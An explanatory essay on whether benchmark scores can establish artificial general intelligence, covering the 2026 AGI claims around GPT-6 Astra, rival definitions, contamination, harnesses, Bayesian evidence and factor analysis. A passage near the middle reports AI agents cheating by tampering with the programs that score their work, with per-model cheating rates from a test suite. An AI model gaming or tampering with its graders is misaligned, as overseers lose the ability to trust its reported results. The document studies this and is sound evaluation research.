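# Benchmark scores as a test of artificial general intelligence, and the ability to build new abstractions

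## What AGI means and what a benchmark score is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, as opposed to a program that can only play chess or translate text. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 as a title for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel. At that time AGI was a distant goal, and its exact meaning mattered little. Companies now announce that they have reached it, and much of the evidence for or against these announcements consists of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers.

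### The claims of September 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Within days, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train the model, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026).

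Neither of them named a test that Astra had passed. A week later, the AGI Society, a research society with its own conference and journal, examined both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It reported that neither contained a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. Astra's most striking score was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games that come without instructions, where it nearly reached the maximum. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, called the result a major milestone in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, but repeated its statement from the benchmark's launch that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

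Brockman's claim was looser than the headlines. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that he left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualifies, then added "I think we're there". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Two of his colleagues had recently given different answers. The Chinese outlet Huxiu reports in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) that within ten days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not quite there and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, put it 80% of the way.

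Huang had already declared in March that AGI had been achieved. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when an AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion, and Huang said "I think it's now", according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia had earlier used a different standard, top-tier scores on professional exams across a range of fields, according to Fox Business.

A good deal of money once depended on what counted as AGI. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft tied Microsoft's rights to when OpenAI declared AGI, and from October 2025 a panel of independent experts would have had to confirm any declaration. Scientific American noted in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* that no one knew how those experts would decide. The panel never had to, because the two companies replaced the AGI clause with fixed dates in April 2026, a little over four months before Brockman's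 briefing, according to Huxiu.

### Three definitions that can disagree

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on performance at jobs, so the natural evidence would come from workplaces. A system could meet it even if it could do only things that people pay for.

A second family of definitions requires the whole range of human cognition. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide it into ten faculties: perception, generation (of speech, text and movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. They propose to test a system on many tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults who have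 finished secondary school, and record for each faculty what share of those adults the system beats. They expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some things most people can do.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, sets a similar bar, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, but it adds scores for ten abilities, each worth 10%, into one number. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5, a 2025 model, got 57%, with long-term memory storage among the worst gaps. Because the scores are added, a system with nine perfect abilities and no long-term memory would score 90%.

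The third definition concerns learning. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The criterion is how much experience a system needs before it can do something new, and the skills it already has don't count by themselves. The idea goes back to François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests.

A system could meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. If it had learned the working habits of every accountant, programmer and paralegal but needed a million examples to learn anything else, it could satisfy OpenAI's definition but not ARC Prize's. A newly built machine that could learn as well as a bright fourteen-year-old would satisfy ARC Prize's definition but not OpenAI's, because no employer would have a use for it yet.

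Astra is a less clear case, and it too fits some definitions better than others. In unfamiliar games it needed fewer moves than the typical human player, which favours the learning definition, at least for games of that kind. Its results on benchmarks of office work and computer use were uneven. The AGI Society lists 41.4% on AutomationBench, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, all figures from OpenAI. Huxiu reports that Astra can finish tasks of about 12 hours alone with a 50% success rate, but only 70-minute tasks with an 80% success rate. These results don't directly measure whether Astra can do "most economically valuable work", and they don't clearly show that it can. As for the full range of human cognition, the AGI Society found that several of the abilities researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence had never been directly evaluated on Astra.

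*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes this kind of comparison systematically. It examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on task performance but not under those based on psychometric profiles or skill acquisition. It could not be judged under the economic definition, because evidence that AI was replacing labour was lacking. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and newer models would change some of the results. The paper's diagnosis still holds, however, that the definitions measure different quantities rather than giving rival estimates of the same one.

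Better data alone will therefore not end the dispute, because people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, for example, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI arrived with the first large language models. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while an early chatbot was general but barely articulate. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, replies in the same article that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first.

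Even "human-level" must be defined before anyone can test for it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools that the phrase doesn't refer to any fixed set of people or tasks. Burnell and colleagues' partial answer is to choose a sample of people and publish the choice. This makes the comparison meaningful, but whether a system counts as human-level then also depends on whether it must beat the median person in the sample or 99% of them.

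### How a benchmark works

The ARC-AGI-3 game tu93 can serve as an example of benchmark items in general. It is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to try things, notice that the patrols move, work out what counts as winning and then plan a route. The game is turn-based, so the testers can count every action.

To measure that, ARC Prize compares AIs with people. Before the launch, it paid about 500 members of the public $115 for a 90-minute session of playing its games, plus $5 for each game they completed. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. An AI does well if it finishes levels in few actions compared with the baseline. Many benchmarks are simpler, with a list of questions, an answer key and a percentage correct.

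Each of these steps required a decision, and other reasonable decisions would have produced a different score. The baseline for each level excludes people who gave up on it. The score counts actions but not thinking time. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, which makes scoring possible but also makes them unlike most of life.

A model also cannot play a game without a harness, the software that determines what the model sees, remembers and can use during a test. The choice of harness can greatly affect the score. Astra's best score was 62.7% when ARC Prize used a harness that carried forward only the notes the model had written for itself, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. In a third set-up, Astra could write and run code, whereas the human testers did not even have a scratch pad. For tu93, Astra wrote one program to navigate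 the maze, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols.

It is unclear which of these results reflects Astra's own ability. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting a model with what its tools add to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, tools included, because that is what people will use. ARC Prize has decided to publish results from both of its harnesses, and says that a future AGI should manage with the sparser one. A score is almost impossible to interpret without a description of the harness used.

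Another problem is contamination, in which test material gets into a model's training data. A model trained on a large part of the internet may have seen any published test, so a high score may show only that it has learned the answers to that test. Burnell and colleagues also worry about models learning strategies for specific items. The usual defence is to keep the items secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on two earlier ARC benchmarks, explains that the organisers report leading scores only on task sets they keep wholly or partly private. Outsiders cannot inspect secret questions, so Burnell and colleagues also want an independent third party to audit them.

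Something similar can happen without a test. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open mathematical problems. According to Huxiu, GPT-5 had found the solutions in the existing literature, and OpenAI deleted the post. The answers were correct, but people had misunderstood where they came from.

A benchmark can also become saturated, which means that leading systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. In May 2026, two leading models scored 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By November 17 a model had reached 100%. ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of the three ARC benchmarks, is saturated. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at exactly 98.5% on it. Two of them, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 35% and 99% on ARC-AGI-3,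 a very large difference that doesn't show in their ARC-AGI-1 scores.

When a benchmark saturates, its makers usually build a harder one, and AI enthusiasts complain that the goalposts have moved. According to Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people downgrade a task to mere mechanics as soon as a machine can do it, in order to keep real intelligence for themselves. A less cynical explanation is that people may have been mistaken about what the test measured. For example, they may have taken skill at chess as a sign of some broader ability, and then found that a machine could play superbly without that ability.

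### Skill, learning and new concepts

There are at least three things it might measure. Consider a baker.

The first is skill, meaning how well someone performs a given task, regardless of how they acquired the ability. A blind tasting will show whether the baker makes an excellent white loaf, but not whether she has baked it twice or ten thousand times.

Learning efficiency is how much skill at new tasks someone gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. When a baker first tries rye flour, for example, we can count the failed loaves before her first good one. Learning efficiency is harder to measure than skill because a fair comparison has to allow for what people have already learned. A baker who has spent years on spelt has a head start with rye over one who has only made white bread.

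Suppose, finally, that all her recipes are lists of weights, and she notices that the weights alone don't explain why some doughs turn out slack and others stiff. After a while she sees that the difference depends on the weight of water divided by the weight of flour, not on the total amounts. A dough with 350 grams of water to 500 of flour behaves like one with 700 to 1,000, because the ratio in both is 70%. Bakers call this ratio hydration. If nobody taught it to her, she has built the concept herself, and she can use it to reason about bagels, ciabatta and breads that are in no recipe book.

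Neither the tasting nor the count of failed loaves would show whether she had done this. A colleague who had memorised two hundred recipes might produce identical bread, and one who had read about hydration in a textbook would reason just as well, but with somebody else's concept. An AI system is trained on much of what people have ever written, so it is far harder to establish which of its concepts came from that text.

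Rival definitions of AGI mostly concern skill and learning. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort them by whether they require a system that can do tasks or one that can learn to do them, and by how wide a range of tasks they cover. They prefer definitions based on learning, partly because these have an obvious measure, the speed of adaptation to a new task. Their scheme has no separate axis for building new concepts, an ability some people find missing in current systems. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. ARC Prize is still working out how to evaluate open-ended innovation.

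The first question is whether benchmark scores, however high or numerous, can establish that a system is generally intelligent. The second is whether the ability to build new abstractions (reusable concepts that keep what many cases share and drop the rest) would be a better criterion than skill or speed of learning, and how anyone could tell that a system had met it.

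## What a high score does and does not show

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that a nearly perfect score on a reasoning test does not show that a model can reason, and that doing as well on many other tests does not show that it is generally intelligent.

### From the score to the ability

The inference he attacks has two premises: a generally intelligent system would get a high score on the test, and this system got a high score. Even if both are true, the system may not be generally intelligent. Logicians call the mistake of concluding that it is "affirming the consequent". Rain makes a street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because a water main may have burst. Likewise, a system may pass a test by a method that works only on that test.

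One of his examples is a test of common sense with sentences such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The reader has to say who "they" are. If "advocated" replaces "feared", the answer changes from the councilmen to the demonstrators. The designers thought that only common sense would get both versions right. But a program might get both right just by having learned from its training text to associate fearing with councilmen and advocating with demonstrators.

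Roitblat also describes an actual case. A Bongard problem shows six drawings that share some feature and six that lack it, and the solver has to say what the feature is. In 2018 Kharagorgiev got passable results on a simplified version, using a neural network he had already trained on a million images made from 24 basic drawing units. This version replaced the open-ended search for a concept with a choice of which of two drawings belonged with the first group, and Kharagorgiev himself supplied most of the intelligence in the system.

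The philosopher Ned Block gave an extreme example of the same idea in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He considers the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for, say, an hour and tries to tell which is which. Block imagines that programmers have stored every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. After each remark from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would pass, although it only searches a list. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He allows that Martians with mental mechanisms very different from ours could be intelligent.

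Nobody could build this machine, because the list would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. This doesn't affect Block's argument about what intelligence is, but it does limit what his example shows about real chatbots in long, free conversations. The limit doesn't apply to a benchmark, since the answers to a few hundred fixed questions would fit on a few sheets of paper.

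Philosophers still dispute what the example proves. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If this is right, a good enough test of behaviour could in principle show that the machine lacks intelligence without anyone examining its inner processes.

### How much a pass should count

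A correct answer can be evidence of what caused it, so Roitblat overstates his case when he writes that benchmarks are "of no value" for inferring the cause. He compares a high score to an empty cookie jar, which doesn't show who took the cookies. But if only one child in the house can reach the shelf, the empty jar is good evidence against that child. Doctors and detectives routinely infer causes from effects without deductive proof, but they need to know how likely the effect would be if the suspected cause were absent.

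Bayes' rule makes this exact. If G stands for "the system is generally intelligent", then

P(G given a pass) = P(pass given G) × P(G) ÷ [P(pass given G) × P(G) + P(pass given not-G) × P(not-G)].

P(G) is the prior, the probability of G before the result is known. In a group of 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 are general and 900 are narrow, the prior for each system is 10%. If general systems pass a test 95% of the time and narrow ones pass 60% of the time, 95 general systems and 540 narrow ones will pass. Only 95 of these 635 are general, so a pass raises the probability from 10% to about 15%.

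Suppose a stricter test lets only 5% of the narrow systems through. Then 45 narrow systems pass along with the 95 general ones, and the probability that a passing system is general rises to about 68%. The general systems did as well as before, so passing the second test is much better evidence only because it is harder to pass without general intelligence.

Someone who started with a prior of 1% would reach only 16% after the system passed the stricter test, so two people with different priors can agree completely about the test and still disagree about the system.

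How much several weak tests can show together depends on how strongly their scores correlate, and why. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, discuss an argument by Chen and colleagues in *Nature* that language models have passed a series of increasingly demanding tests, which together justify calling them generally intelligent. Subasioglu and Subasioglu reply that such a series inherits whatever is wrong with its tests. If a system's results on the looser test and four others like it were independent, five passes would raise the probability from 10% to about 53%. If any system that passed one of the five also passed the rest, five passes would raise it only to 15%, the same as one pass.

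Nobody knows the true percentages for any real benchmark, but there is reason to think that undeserved passes are a smaller share when people take an exam than when machines do. A large vocabulary is some evidence of general ability in children, because the two tend to go together, whereas a model's developers determine its vocabulary. Practising for 20 hours raises a student's score on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, by 115 points, according to a figure Roitblat cites from the College Board, which runs the exam. A language model has had access to far more practice material than a student could memorise in that time. An exam that is fairly good at preventing teenagers from passing by cramming may therefore be very bad at preventing models from doing so.

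### Getting the score without the ability

The crudest way to get a high score is to have seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that OpenAI published in August 2024, gives a model real problems from public software projects and runs automatic tests on its solutions. The original solutions are also public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated. Moen's *OpenAI Abandons SWE-bench Verified After Finding 59% of Failed Tests Were Flawed* (2026) reports that the company found evidence that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had all trained on solutions to its problems. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and no longer meaningful improvements in programming.

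OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Within eight months the leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, and OpenAI then audited that benchmark for flaws too. Models certainly got better at programming, but the score alone doesn't show how much of the rise came from that improvement.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) discusses GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems in mathematics. When researchers wrote similar new problems, models did significantly worse on them, probably because the originals had got into their training data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. It recommends tests that add new questions every month or generate them on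 the spot, as well as question sets under strict access controls.

Keeping questions secret and writing new ones help less if a developer trains a model for the type of test, because the developer can write thousands of similar questions without seeing the real ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. It can happen without bad faith. Bean and colleagues point out that researchers trying to raise scores on a popular benchmark develop techniques that suit that benchmark in particular. When Chollet introduced the first ARC test in 2019, he warned that optimising for a set of metrics often leads to shortcuts in everything the metrics leave out (quoted in Roitblat).

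A model can also use a shortcut, relying on some feature of the questions that happens to go with the right answer. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example of a question that can expose one. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, since the smaller ones still count. A solver that has learned to use every number in a word problem may subtract the five and get 185. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that all the models they tested did substantially worse when problems contained irrelevant details like this. Newer models may not make this mistake, but anyone can check by comparing their scores with and without such details.

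A model's score can depend on the layout of a question as well as on what the model knows. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes a study of 11 language models in which changing the order of the multiple-choice answers could affect performance.

Finally, an AI agent can cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model behind the September claims, cheated in 0.8% of runs, and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini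 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

One can't subtract these cheating rates from a model's benchmark scores, because the model may cheat more or less often on other tasks, and a benchmark may be harder to cheat on. But if a model cheats in half of its runs, a pass from an automatic grader is weak evidence that it did the task until somebody checks how it passed.

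### How well benchmark makers defend their tests

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. They use the term "construct" for an ability, such as reasoning or intelligence, that nobody can measure directly the way one measures height. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is said to measure.

Part of the evidence for construct validity comes from comparing tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics as an example. If the benchmarks MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity). The scores should also correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a mathematics test's scores correlated as strongly with reading scores as with other mathematics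 scores, the test might be measuring how well models read the questions.

To find out how seriously benchmark makers take such matters, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. From these, 29 experts selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts answered 21 questions about each article, covering what ability the benchmark was supposed to measure, how its makers chose the tasks and scored the answers, and what they claimed based on the results.

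Nearly every article had at least one weakness. About 78% defined the ability in question, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of cases, all the questions came from whatever datasets were easily available. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results, so readers of the others could not easily tell a real difference between models from chance. Just 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

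The choice of questions can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. Students take AIME, an American mathematics competition, without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's AIME score would not predict its performance on problems with larger numbers, which have been difficult for language models.

When two experts independently read the same 46 articles for the review, their agreement was only moderate, 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The review also left out benchmarks that companies had released without peer review and covered nothing after 2024, so its figures don't apply to ARC-AGI-3 or the other recent tests on which OpenAI reported Astra's results.

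Five of the review's eight recommendations would directly reduce undeserved passes: define the ability, control for other abilities that affect the score, sample questions properly, check for contamination and analyse the errors. The other three are to disclose reused material, use statistics when comparing models and justify the test's validity. Bean and colleagues apply all eight to GSM8K and judge it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they are less sure about its use as a test of logical reasoning.

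So the same score can be good evidence for a narrow claim but poor evidence for a broad one. Roitblat accepts that a test on X-rays is appropriate if a hospital wants a program that reads them correctly, whether or not it reads them as a radiologist would. He objects when people treat the result as a sign of something broader, especially general intelligence.

### Controls from animal and infant psychology

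Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks AI researchers should learn from people who study minds that cannot explain their own thinking. Her *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, begins with a case study of a horse.

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with his hoof. In 1904 an official German inquiry declared his abilities genuine, and he could perform even when his trainer was absent. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that the horse failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been stopping his taps when he saw small, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression. Pfungst's controls worked like the stricter test in the calculation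 above, because a horse could not pass them by reading faces.

Research on infants shows how long it can take to settle such a question. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched a puppet fail to climb a hill. A second puppet then pushed it up in one scene, and a third pushed it down in another. Almost all the babies then reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred kindness. In 2012 Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill in the helping scene but did not bounce in the hindering one. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scene, the babies preferred the hinderer, and when both scenes had a bounce, the babies chose the two equally often. Hamlin, the original study's first author, replied in 2015 that the new scenes might have obscured the climber's goal. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

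Mitchell says this kind of back-and-forth is common in psychology but rare in AI. She and Martha Lewis tried something similar with letter puzzles, such as "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" A 2023 paper had compared GPT-3 with people on four tests of analogy, one of them made up of these puzzles, and reported that GPT-3 did better on three and came close on the fourth. Mitchell and Lewis gave people and GPT models the same kind of puzzle with a shuffled alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. The people did about as well as before, but the models did much worse. The result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026 because it concerns old ones, but the method is just as useful now.

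Controls and new variations are two of her six principles. The others are to watch for one's own tendency to see human qualities in machines, to investigate how a system gets its answers, to distinguish a lack of ability from a failure to display it, and to study errors and publish negative results. How a system gets its answers can change what its score shows, since models have sometimes solved ARC puzzles using rules that their designers did not intend.

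Testing with controls takes longer than running a benchmark, and it can't guarantee the right conclusion, because a control rules out only an explanation that somebody has thought of. Researchers also have to make new tests from time to time, because once they publish their shuffled alphabets, the next model may have trained on them.

### Why a low score can mislead too

A failing score alone doesn't show whether a model lacks the ability or its training data never covered the material. Subasioglu and Subasioglu compare the second case with asking a competent adult about a subject she has never encountered. Nobody would call her unintelligent for not knowing the answer.

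A low score may also be the fault of the test. Moen reports that nearly 60% of the SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's models failed had fundamentally broken tests. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required particular output formats, which can themselves be difficult for a model to produce. A poor harness can also lower a score, as the large difference between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

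Psychologists distinguish between competence, what someone can do, and performance, what they do on a particular occasion. Jean Piaget thought that babies under about nine months did not know that hidden objects still exist, because they did not search for them. Many later researchers have argued that younger babies do know this but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements. Mitchell cites a similar gap that Hu and Frank found in small language models in 2024. The probabilities these models assigned to sentences showed a grasp of grammar, but the models did badly when asked to judge whether sentences were grammatical.

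A bad harness makes failure weaker evidence against general intelligence. On the stricter test above, 5 of the 100 general systems and 855 of the 900 narrow ones fail, so by Bayes' rule a failure lowers the probability of general intelligence from 10% to about 0.6%. If a bad harness raises the number of general systems that fail from 5 to 50, a failure lowers the probability only to about 5.5%.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu think the problem can't be solved, because any measurement of what a system can do now mixes its capacity with its exposure to the material. They are right that a single score can't separate the two, but testers can first check whether a model has the background knowledge a question requires, as Bean and colleagues recommend, or give it the missing facts and test it again.

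## Whether benchmark scores share a common factor

A system may pass one test by a trick that works only on that test. It is much harder to imagine a single trick that would work on tests of programming, chemistry, law and competition mathematics. A system that does well on all of these seems to have some general ability, and this is the strongest case for using benchmark scores as evidence of general intelligence.

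How strongly passing several benchmarks supports a claim of general intelligence depends on why the scores are correlated. Five passes are much stronger evidence than one if the results are independent, but no stronger if every system that passes one test passes them all. Scores on AI benchmarks are highly correlated. A general ability would produce such correlations, but so would a weakness shared by the tests, such as answers that resemble something in the training data. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about a similar pattern in people's test scores.

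### The common factor in human testing

In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. He proposed that a single underlying variable explained this, and called it g, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the pattern has held up across many tests and populations.

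Factor analysis is a way of looking for such a variable. It starts from a table of correlations, in which 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that they have no such relationship. Here are some invented results for four tests:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
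| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Suppose the tests have only one factor in common. Each test then has a loading, which is its correlation with that factor, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. If we multiply vocabulary's correlation with arithmetic by its correlation with puzzles, then divide by the correlation between arithmetic and puzzles, we get the square of vocabulary's loading: 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. Dividing the top row by 0.9 gives loadings of 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for memory.

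This used four of the six correlations, so we can use the other two as a check. Memory and arithmetic should correlate at 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and memory and puzzles at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Both match the table. Real data rarely fit this well. If memory and puzzles had correlated at 0.7, we would suspect that they shared something the other tests lacked and add a second factor.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance in its scores (a measure of how much people differ on the test) that the factor accounts for. The four squares are 81%, 64%, 49% and 36%, an average of 57.5%. Many researchers instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. It mixes what the tests share with what is peculiar to each, so it gives a higher figure for the same table, about 67%. A third figure is the factor's share of only the variance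 that the tests have in common, which is 100% here because there is only one factor. All three kinds of percentage appear in research on AI, and it is easy to compare one kind with another by mistake.

In people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in test scores. Krakauer also reports that g factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and that g predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. g is clearly a real statistical regularity, but it may not be a single ability.

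In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that overlapping samples of small abilities could produce the same pattern. If the mind had a thousand unrelated, equally important skills, and each test used a random selection of them (81% for vocabulary, 64% for arithmetic, 49% for puzzles and 36% for memory), the tests would overlap and their scores would correlate. The expected correlations would be exactly those in the table above, even though nobody would have a general ability. According to another theory, mutualism, abilities help one another develop, as when reading builds vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric g, the pattern in the scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that would cause it.

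### The same analysis with AI models

Krakauer treated AI models as test-takers. He collected the scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, with a mean of 0.82. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component of these models' scores, which he calls G, accounted for 90% of the variance.

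He then grouped the models by release date. G accounted for 92% among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77% among seven from the following six months. He explains the drop by saying that the laboratories at first all took the same approach, training larger models on more data, and then began to specialise. For the next period, he had only four models, with scores on a smaller set of four benchmarks. G accounted for 64% among these, but he accepts that four models are too few to establish a second factor.

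The fall of G is much less certain than its existence. When Krakauer shuffled the scores to destroy any real correlation, the first component for a group of seven models explained more than about 58% of the variance in one shuffle out of twenty. The actual figures of 92% and 77% are well above that, so each group probably has a common factor, but a difference between two groups of seven is weak evidence of a trend. His test for a change over time gave a significant result, though he concedes that it doesn't separate a change in structure from the general improvement of models. The fall may also result from rising scores. The average rose from 59% in the earlier group to 80% in the later one, and as models approach the maximum, their scores differ less, which leaves less to correlate.

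Krakauer also argues that G hides trade-offs between abilities, such as knowledge and programming. After he removed G from the five core benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them became negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. But G was almost a plain average of the five scores, and subtracting the average of five numbers from each one leaves some remainders negative whenever others are positive. This alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, so the negative average isn't evidence of trade-offs.

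Larger samples support the main finding. Krakauer cites a study by Ilić and Gignac in which one factor accounted for about 66% of the variance across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, with up to three factors larger than chance would produce. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, on twelve benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79% of the variance, and only one factor was larger than chance would produce. Zhu notes that *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight factors using a more permissive rule for when to stop adding them. The number of factors therefore depends partly on the analyst's choices, but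 all of these studies found a large first factor.

### Epoch's index and tests left out of the analysis

The research group Epoch AI turns this first dimension into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. A model should score 50% when C equals D. Epoch estimates all three from benchmark scores, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model with a capability of 150 should therefore score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. The index can compare models that have never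 taken the same test.

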